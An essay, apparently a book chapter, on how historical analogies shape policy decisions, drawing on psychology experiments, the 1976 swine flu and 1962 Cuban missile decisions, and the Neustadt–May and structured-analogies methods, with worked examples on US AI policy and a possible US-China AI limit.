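An irrelevant resemblance to a past event can affect people's advice without their noticing. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and American officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

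Students who read the version with echoes of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response, even though those echoes had no bearing on whether intervention would work. They did not see the crisis as more like that war than the other students did. If they had, a teacher could have pointed out the differences, but it is harder to correct a comparison that people don't know they are making.

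Gilovich found a similar effect among professionals. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional player in the same position. All these samples are very small, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

### If Saddam is Hitler

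Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush compared Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, used the comparison to study how people assign the other roles in such an analogy. In the first two days of the war, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to match Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia with people and countries from the 1930s and 1940s.

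Thirty-nine students found no match for Bush, though some may have thought there wasn't a good one. Spellman and Holyoak analysed the 42 students who gave full and recognisable answers, and 81 percent matched Bush and the United States with a leader and that leader's own country. Twenty-one chose Roosevelt and the wartime United States, and 13 chose Churchill and Britain. This choice also affected how they matched other countries. About half of the students who had not already used Britain matched it with Saudi Arabia, but none of the others did.

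In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but different in emphasis. Of the 50 students with usable answers, 88 percent again matched Bush and the United States to a leader and that leader's own country. Students tended to cast Bush as Churchill if their history had focused on Churchill and Britain, and as Roosevelt if it had focused on Roosevelt and the United States.

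The choice between Churchill and Roosevelt could affect policy, because Churchill wanted to resist Hitler early, whereas Roosevelt's America went to war only after Japan attacked it. But Spellman and Holyoak told the students to accept the comparison with Hitler and didn't ask them for policy advice, so the experiments can't show whether anyone changed their mind about the war. They do show that checking the facts behind an analogy is not enough, because three paragraphs of accurate history changed what the analogy meant. Two accurate briefings on the Manhattan Project, one focused on General Groves's factories and the other on the spy Klaus Fuchs, could likewise leave officials with opposite views of a secret AI programme.

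### Lessons about real events

Ghilani and her colleagues ran four experiments to test whether a lesson from history changes what people expect from ongoing events. In each experiment, participants read one of two lessons about the past and then made predictions about the present.

| Participants | Lesson about the past | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 students, mostly Belgian (2015) | The Versailles Treaty was too harsh on Germany, or the Munich Agreement was too soft | How Iran would use nuclear energy after a tough or a conciliatory American approach | No overall effect, but signs of one among less informed people |
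| 392 British adults (2016) | The same | The same | No overall effect, but a difference between less and better informed people |
| 361 people, mostly Belgian and French (2016–17) | American airstrikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 caused the 9/11 attacks, or prevented a worse one | Whether Italian military action would weaken the Islamic State group | An overall effect |
| 397 people, mostly Belgian (after the 2017 referendum) | Kosovo's 1991 referendum was a major or a minor cause of the later war | What would happen in Catalonia after its own referendum | No effect |

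Across all 1,282 participants, the lessons shifted predictions by 0.08 standard deviations, too small a shift to distinguish from zero. Better informed people largely ignored the lessons, but among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the shift was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 59th percentile.

The evidence for this difference is mixed. Ghilani and colleagues first noticed it while exploring the data from the first experiment, then predicted it for the second and found it again. It was weaker in the third and absent from the fourth, perhaps because the referendum was partly to blame in both versions of the Kosovo lesson. The difference also appeared consistently on only one measure, in which participants had to divide 100 percent among three possible outcomes.

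The third experiment's results are also odd. The article reports that people who read that the 1998 airstrikes had caused 9/11 were more pessimistic about the Italian action, but the raw averages in its table show the opposite. The groups' earlier expectations were too similar to explain this discrepancy, so one set of figures may be mislabeled.

In the first two experiments, people's knowledge of the past made no apparent difference. In the third, the lesson had much the same effect whether or not people thought the two cases were alike. If these results hold up, a legislator who understands the AI industry will be harder to mislead with a bad comparison than one who has read a lot about Sputnik.

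### What leaders remember

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that an event influences leaders most if they experienced it themselves, early in their adult lives, and if it had serious consequences for them or their country. It also influences people more if they know few other cases. These conditions don't make the event a good guide to the present. Jervis thought that leaders remember how an event turned out but pay little attention to why, so the lessons they draw are "superficial and overgeneralized" (quoted in Blair and colleagues).

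The discussions after the attacks of 11 September 2001 fit his account. The next day, President George W. Bush was frustrated that his advisers were all thinking about the Gulf War, the last big war the United States had fought. Mumford, drawing on the journalist Bob Woodward's reporting, writes that Bush himself thought of Vietnam, the war of his youth. Vietnam was a shared formative event and a common reference for Bush and his officials, but they drew different lessons from it about what to do. Bush worried about losing the public's trust, Colin Powell about fighting without a strategic plan, and Donald Rumsfeld about pauses in the bombing.

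Survey evidence for such generational effects is weaker than one might expect. *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* used a Gulf War survey to test the sociologist Karl Mannheim's theory that the events of people's youth do the most to shape their political outlook. Generation mattered more for which analogy people chose than for their view of the war.

Dan Reiter, another political scientist, studied whether small powers joined alliances or stayed neutral after the two world wars. In a 1994 article, "Learning, Realism, and Alliances", he found that a country's own experience in the last world war explained its choice much better than the level of threat it faced. Norway and the Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War, tried to do so again in the Second until Germany invaded them, and joined NATO in 1949. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of both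 wars and remained neutral. Belgium was one exception. It allied with France after the German invasion of 1914 but returned to neutrality in 1936.

Reiter's work is valuable because he compared many countries, including ones whose policies had succeeded. It also illustrates Jervis's complaint, since a government that judges neutrality only by its result doesn't learn why it succeeded or failed. Sweden's neutrality survived partly because Germany could buy Swedish iron ore without invading, and Norway's failed partly because that ore passed through a Norwegian port.

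In his 1983 article "When Will They Ever Learn?", Russell Leng followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three crises each. A government that had done badly in one crisis tended to bargain more coercively in the next, as though its only mistake had been to look weak, and the confrontations tended to get worse. The dispute over chips could escalate in the same way if either government decides after each round that it should have been tougher. But Leng could study only rivals that had three crises, which leaves out pairs that learned to get along after their first, so his sample probably makes leaders look like worse learners than they are.

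Leaders also differ in how they use analogies. Stephen Dyson and Thomas Preston (2006) examined leaders' expertise and "conceptual complexity", or how readily they see several sides of a question, which researchers estimate from their own words. They found that leaders with more complex thinking used analogies in more sophisticated ways, while those with little foreign policy experience relied more on events familiar to their own culture and generation. Studies of this kind cannot easily separate the leader's influence from that of the advisers and the crisis.

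### The swine flu decision of 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus seemed to be related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which was then estimated to have killed about half a million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

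In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May used the decision as an example of how an unexamined analogy can dominate policymakers' thinking. Neustadt had already investigated the decision for the government with the physician Harvey Fineberg. They found that officials stated the comparison with 1918 with more certainty as it moved up the hierarchy. Scientists said that a pandemic was possible. Within days, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. That is roughly the 1918 death toll adjusted for population growth, assuming nothing else had changed.

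The situation in 1976 differed from 1918 in many ways. Many victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors in 1976 could treat with antibiotics. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been far milder. The 1976 virus had infected perhaps 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, but nobody had found it spreading anywhere else. Experts later put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody had asked them for a figure before Ford decided. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's vaccine committee, asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but got no clear answer.

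Vaccination began in October, but the pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the program because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis.

Ford had good reason to buy the vaccine, since even a 2 percent chance of half a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. His advisers also feared that a pandemic would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. But the case for making the vaccine was much stronger than the case for injecting it before the virus had appeared anywhere else. Officials had 1918 in mind and treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision.

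### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Neustadt and May contrast the swine flu decision with the discussions that followed, in which officials and military chiefs raised several precedents and argued about them:

- **Pearl Harbor.** George Ball and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, said that a surprise air strike would resemble Japan's attack in 1941. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was false. Japan had struck without warning, thousands of miles from home, whereas the United States had publicly warned against putting such missiles ninety miles from Florida.
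- **Munich.** Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told the president that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler.
- **Suez and Hungary.** In 1956 Soviet troops had crushed a revolt in Hungary while the Western allies were quarrelling over the Suez Canal. Some advisers feared that Moscow would move against West Berlin while Washington was busy with Cuba.
- **July 1914.** Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War, and feared stumbling into war in the same way.

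The US deployment of missiles in Turkey was also a precedent. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy said the Soviet deployment in Cuba was as if the United States had suddenly started putting missiles in Turkey, and his national security adviser had to tell him that it had.

Kennedy chose a blockade. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey. Neustadt and May credit the officials with testing their comparisons and listening to people who knew the Soviet leaders, such as Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow. More time does not explain the difference from 1976, since Kennedy announced the blockade six days after learning of the missiles, while Ford announced his plan eleven days after the head of the federal disease agency wrote the main memo recommending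 it.

The Pearl Harbor analogy helped to restrain the people in the room. By the usual warnings about analogies, it should have misled them, because the attack was a vivid and painful memory for all of them and Acheson had a point about the differences. Blair and colleagues cite research by Dominic Tierney on how Kennedy's moral view of the 1941 attack affected which military responses he preferred. The analogy raised the question of what kind of country the United States wanted to be, and Acheson's objections, mainly about warning and distance, did not settle it.

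Kennedy was also lucky. American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion, and no discussion of Munich or 1914 would have revealed this. The decisions about the flu vaccine and Cuba also differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show that arguing over precedents caused the better result.

### Conditions for good and bad use

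Scholars commonly warn against relying on one vivid case that looks like the present and that nobody disputes. They recommend comparing several cases, checking whether the same causes are at work, stating the differences, and learning what actually happened in each case. The evidence for this advice varies widely.

| An analogy is more likely to mislead when | It is more likely to inform when | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from case studies |
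|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders consider one past case | They compare several | Moderate | Swine flu against Cuba |
| The cases merely look alike | The same causes are at work | Good on what people recall, thinner on what they advise | Korea and Vietnam |
| The memory stirs strong emotion | Leaders can examine it calmly | Weak | Mixed: 1918 against Pearl Harbor |
| Nobody objects | Colleagues state the differences | Very little | Cuba, though dissent failed over Vietnam |
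| Leaders know only the outcome | They know the source case well | None so far | Mixed: Eden knew the 1930s well |

The advice to compare several cases has the best support from both kinds of evidence. In a 1983 follow-up to their fortress experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that students who had compared two similar stories were more likely to solve the medical puzzle than students who had read only one. The comparison helped them see the principle the stories shared. The advice also has some support from forecasting experiments with structured analogies, in which experts list and rate several past cases before making a prediction.

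Experiments have clearly shown that surface similarity affects which cases people remember. The experimental evidence that it also changes policy advice comes largely from Gilovich's study of 42 students. Khong's work on Vietnam adds evidence from a real decision, in which most officials proceeded even though the causes were different than in the earlier cases.

People overestimate how reliably strong emotion signals that an analogy is misleading. The Zelensky speeches tested in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* changed people's feelings far more often than their opinions. Leaders under pressure may react differently from survey participants, but a painful memory, such as that of Pearl Harbor, can also make them cautious.

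Dissent seems to help only if the leader is willing to listen. George Ball's 1964 memo against the Korean analogy changed nothing. In 1962, Robert Kennedy, who had the advantage of being the president's brother, had persuaded several colleagues with an analogy open to more obvious objections.

Surprisingly little evidence supports the advice to study the historical case behind an analogy. The Strategist fairly observes that few people who mention Munich know it in detail and that officials rarely have time to study it. But Anthony Eden was Britain's foreign secretary when Hitler marched into the Rhineland, and his first-hand knowledge did not save him from disaster at Suez. It may even have made him more confident. In experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, knowing about the present situation seemed to protect people, but knowing about the past did not. Eden's failure fits this pattern, because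 he misjudged Nasser and Eisenhower, the leaders he was dealing with in 1956.

### Objections to the evidence

Historians write more about disasters than about decisions that went smoothly, which makes analogies look dangerous. Suppose leaders use a historical analogy in nine out of ten major decisions, and the analogies make no difference to the outcomes. A historian who studied only the failures would still find an analogy in nine out of ten of them. To show that analogies do harm, one would also need to know how often leaders used them in successful decisions.

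Few scholars have tried to find out when analogies inform leaders and when they mislead them. In an earlier book on the "lessons" of the past, May concluded that policymakers usually seize on the first comparison that comes to mind, but he based this on a few cases he chose himself. Later writers have mostly added cases in which analogies failed, such as the use of lessons from Vietnam in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Reiter's study is less selective because he included countries whether or not their choices had worked, but he measured whether experience influenced governments, not whether it led them to choose well.

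Another objection is that students are not leaders. A student who recommends war in a questionnaire will not have to fight it, and has no staff to point out mistakes. Professionals may also start with firmer views, so an irrelevant detail might affect them less. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* compared State Department employees with ordinary Americans in identical experiments and found that the employees had stronger preferences on war and peace and were more opposed to attacking other democracies.

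But experience does not fully protect people from misleading analogies, as Gilovich's football coaches show. Blair and colleagues cite work by Joshua Kertzer showing that experiments on the public usually give similar results with political elites, and other research showing that foreign policy specialists in government are particularly inclined to reason from past cases. How much leaders know about an issue may matter more than their rank. Senior officials have years of background in arms control or trade to help them resist a misleading comparison, but many have very little in AI, which puts them closer to the less informed participants in the experiments by Ghilani and colleagues.

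Defenders of analogies also say that nobody can reason about policy without precedents, which is largely true. A general rule such as "deterrence works" summarizes past cases, and using the rule without naming the cases only makes them harder to check. Jervis called analogies a "shortcut to rationality", a phrase Mumford quotes while warning that shortcuts can be dangerous. Gick and Holyoak's results also count against avoiding analogies altogether. Most of their students failed because they overlooked a helpful story, but hardly any students without a story solved the puzzle.

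The objection does not excuse Ford's advisers. They could have kept 1918 in mind and still spent an afternoon discussing the precedents of 1957 and 1968, which many of them had lived through as working doctors or officials.

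## How to test an analogy, with a worked example

Ford's advisers had no routine for questioning the comparison with 1918. Scholars have since published at least two such routines. Neustadt and May's method requires only paper and a few colleagues, and it produces a better-informed argument. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's method, "structured analogies", requires a panel of experts and produces a forecast.

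### Neustadt and May's questions

Neustadt and May wanted to slow the "plunge toward action", as Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, recounts. They noticed that officials in a crisis usually start by debating what to do. Their main steps come before that debate:

1. Write down what is known about the situation, what is unclear, and what people are presuming.
2. For each analogy that comes up, list its likenesses to the present and its differences from it.
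3. Draw a timeline of the issue, going back as far as is practical. Ask "what's the story?" before "what's the problem?"
4. Test the presumptions by asking people what odds they would give, and what new fact would change their minds.

The list of presumptions is the hardest to write, because people seldom notice what they take for granted. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's simple rule for the second step. The analyst writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and heads the columns "similar" and "different". Under May's rule, anyone who can't list at least three points in each column should consult a historian.

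Neustadt and May named the last question after Russell Alexander, who had asked it about the flu vaccine. The National Academies' *Reflections*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's report on the vaccine decision, gives a short version: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" The words "to what" make people name an alternative in advance. For example, in 1976 the government could have made the vaccine and promised to start injecting it only after a second outbreak of a given size.

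Asking for odds has a similar purpose. If two advisers give different numbers, each has to explain why, and the explanations show where they disagree. The flu experts hated giving odds because they thought it unprofessional to put a number on something they could not measure, so the health secretary heard only that a pandemic was a strong possibility.

### "DeepSeek is Sputnik"

Suppose an American official had tried these steps at the end of January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model had just alarmed investors and politicians. The official's notes might have looked like this:

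| Question | Notes |
|---|---|
| **Known** | R1 came close to the best American models at a low reported cost. OpenAI had released a model of the same kind first. |
| **Unclear** | DeepSeek's total spending, how many chips it had, and how good the American companies' unreleased models were |
| **Presumed** | The United States has lost its lead, and public spending will win it back. |
| **Likenesses** | A communist rival, a public surprise, and a real achievement by a country that was behind overall |
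| **Differences** | A private company built R1, it used American chips, and American AI companies already had plenty of private money. |
| **What would change our minds** | Which country's models lead a year from now, on tests whose questions developers have not seen |

The comparison passes May's test, with three likenesses and three differences. Most comparisons would, since the rule mainly catches people who know very little about one of the cases. A more useful test is to ask which likenesses and differences affect the proposed policy. The presence of a communist rival has no bearing on whether public spending would work, but the abundance of private money does, because American space research depended on the government in 1957 and the leading AI companies did not in 2025.

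A timeline would have helped too. DeepSeek had published its training cost estimate of about $5.6 million in late December 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. The estimate covered the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and left out research, staff and buying chips. An official who knew this would have been less inclined to think a Chinese company had suddenly made American spending pointless.

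The official could then have put Alexander's question to both sides. A supporter of the Sputnik comparison might have agreed to give up the spending plan if American models still led a year later. A sceptic might have agreed to support it if Chinese developers had by then released the world's best model several times running. The result would have favoured the sceptic, because the best Chinese models were still some months behind even in December 2026. But both advisers would have had to commit before they knew this, and many people who are sure of an analogy would refuse.

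The evidence that these steps improve decisions is thin. Neustadt and May developed them from case studies, knowing how each decision had turned out. Their best example of success is the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy's advisers handled it without the procedure, which Neustadt and May published 24 years later.

The lists also don't show how much weight each entry deserves. The political scientist Graham Allison used May's method to compare the United States and China with the European powers of 1914. He found seven similarities and seven differences, and concluded that war in the coming decade was more likely than he had thought, though still unlikely. Someone else could accept all fourteen points and come to a different conclusion.

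### Structured analogies

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare their proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked one member, who had long experience of such work, about similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known about those projects when he made his own guess, but had not used them.

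Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a way to make experts use what they know:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
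4. The expert lists how each case resembles the present one and how it differs, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to how the case ended.
5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast, using a rule chosen beforehand. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar.

The experts supply the cases but don't make the forecast, because their own predictions can be less accurate than the administrator's rule. In Green and Armstrong's test, the experts also gave their own predictions, and in 22 instances these contradicted the cases they had just listed. A quarter of those predictions were right, while the administrator's rule, applied to the same experts' cases, was right 45 percent of the time.

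### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, disguising the ones that experts might recognise. The eight included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, a sit-in by artists at a gallery, and a quarrel over river water based on one between Iraq and Syria in 1975. For each conflict, experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. The percentages below are averages across all eight.

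| How the forecasts were made | Forecasts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with one case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more cases | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. A companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), reports that students got 29 percent of their forecasts right, and that experts with at least five years' experience did worse than those with less. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts were right less often when they felt sure of a forecast (28 percent) than when they doubted it (41 percent).

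Experts who thought of one similar case were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who tried the method but could not think of any. A single analogy was therefore hardly better than none, which is the result most relevant to anyone who reasons from Sputnik alone. Most of the improvement came from experts who had several cases. Knowing more cases may not be what made them more accurate, though, since someone who can list three similar takeovers probably knows more about takeovers in general.

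The 60 percent figure is the most likely to mislead. It is based on 23 forecasts, and even if these were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. It also applies only to experts who had direct experience of their closest case, or whose close relatives or friends did. When experts knew the case only from other people's accounts, 37 percent of forecasts were right. Nobody now in government took part in the first efforts to control the atomic bomb, so the lower figure is a better guide to how accurate the method could be for AI policy.

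The overall result depends heavily on one conflict. Experts using structured analogies were right about the water dispute in 92 percent of forecasts, compared with half for unaided experts. Without that dispute, the averages fall to 39 percent with structured analogies and 29 percent without them. It was also the only dispute between countries, so the method may be promising for forecasting treaties, but the evidence is a single case. Unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute, with 73 percent of forecasts correct compared with 57 percent for those using structured analogies.

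According to the 2004 version of their paper, Green and Armstrong recruited experts by email, and only about 1.3 percent of the people they emailed took part. They did not always assign participants to the two methods at random. The analogies questionnaire also took more work, so the people who completed it may have been more careful to begin with.

Green and Armstrong also had a stake in the result, since they had invented the method and written the descriptions of the conflicts. They took some precautions. They settled on their main rule before checking its accuracy, and they reported four other rules that did worse. They also counted experts who could think of no similar case as unaided, which slightly raised the rival method's score.

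Later tests have been less impressive. In *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009) tried a simpler version in which the experts made the final forecast themselves, and found no statistical evidence that it beat unaided judgement. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) used the simpler version again, asking experts in technology policy and forecasting to predict how many people would take up two government schemes, one of which gave students up to €400 towards a laptop. Analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, who worked on both studies, had been one of the experts in Green and Armstrong's test, so the later work is not entirely independent.

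Analogies helped more when experts discussed them. In the 2014 study, five experts met for dinner, listed and rated their own analogies, and then discussed them until they agreed on a forecast. They improved on unaided judgement by 54.4 percent. This was only one group on one evening, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. Still, the result suggests that officials who list analogies should argue about them afterwards, as Neustadt and May would have wanted.

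### Will the United States and China agree to limit AI?

A similar method can give a rough answer to whether the United States and China will agree by the end of 2030 on a binding limit on AI that each can check. The limit might be a cap on the computing power that a company can use to train a model. The ratings in this table are invented for illustration. A real exercise would collect cases and ratings from several experts who did not know one another's answers.

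| Case | Likeness | Difference | Rating | A binding limit that each side could check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | The leader in a new technology proposed the limits | Only one side had the bomb | 7 | No |
| **Haldane mission, 1912** | Two trading partners were in a costly contest | Warships took years to build | 5 | No |
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Rivals wanted to stop spending so much | The main powers had just fought on the same side | 4 | Yes |
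| **SALT I, 1972** | Two hostile superpowers each feared the other's lead | Satellites could count missile silos | 6 | Yes |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Civilian and military work look much alike | Neither side thought the weapons decisive | 6 | No, since it lacked verification |

In the Haldane mission, a British minister went to Berlin to persuade Germany to slow its naval build-up. The talks failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. The Washington treaty capped the battleships of five powers, and SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers.

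To get a probability, add up the ratings of the cases that ended in "yes" and divide by the total of all the ratings:

*(4 + 6) / (7 + 5 + 4 + 6 + 6) = 10/28, or about 36 percent*

Green and Armstrong's own rule is to forecast the outcome of the most similar case. Here that case is the Baruch Plan, so the forecast is "no", with no probability attached. Their rule was right 46 percent of the time. They also tried choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity, which was right 39 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that a weighted percentage like this one is accurate, but it does let readers see how much each case contributes and how the result changes when an entry changes.

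The ratings make little difference. Counting all five cases equally gives two in five, or 40 percent. Leaving out the two naval cases gives 6/19, about 32 percent. But someone who considered only one case would get 0 percent from the Baruch Plan or 100 percent from SALT I.

The definition of a "yes" matters much more. The Biological Weapons Convention was a binding limit that neither side could check. If a binding limit alone were enough, the convention would count as a success and the forecast would rise to 16/28, or 57 percent. The Washington treaty is debatable too. It had no inspectors, and it counts as checkable here only because battleships are hard to hide.

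Choosing the cases is still a matter of judgement. An optimist could add the partial test ban of 1963 and the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Rating each of them 5 would raise the forecast to 20/38, or 53 percent. A pessimist could look for more failures, but they would be harder to find, because people remember treaties better than failed talks.

Allison's work on war between the United States and China shows how much the choice of historical cases can change the answer. His comparison with 1914 led him to call war unlikely, but he also led a study of 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them (75 percent) ended in war. Part of the difference is that the estimate based on 1914 covered only the next decade. The rest depends on whether those 16 cases are the right ones to compare with the United States and China.

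New facts can also change the ratings. Suppose engineers found a reliable way to check from outside how a data centre was using its chips. SALT I would then be a better match and the Biological Weapons Convention a worse one. If SALT I's rating rose from 6 to 8 and the Convention's fell from 6 to 3, the forecast would rise to 12/27, about 44 percent. Here the answer to Alexander's question, what would change the forecast, is a technical advance that governments could fund.

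Even the original 36 percent is probably too high, because in all five cases a government had seriously proposed limits. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and report incidents, but they are not negotiating limits, and the White House opposes global governance of AI. If the chance of serious negotiations starting in time were one in three, the forecast would fall to about 12 percent. The one-in-three figure is also invented. A better estimate would have to come from people who know what the two governments want now, because the five past cases provide no evidence of that.
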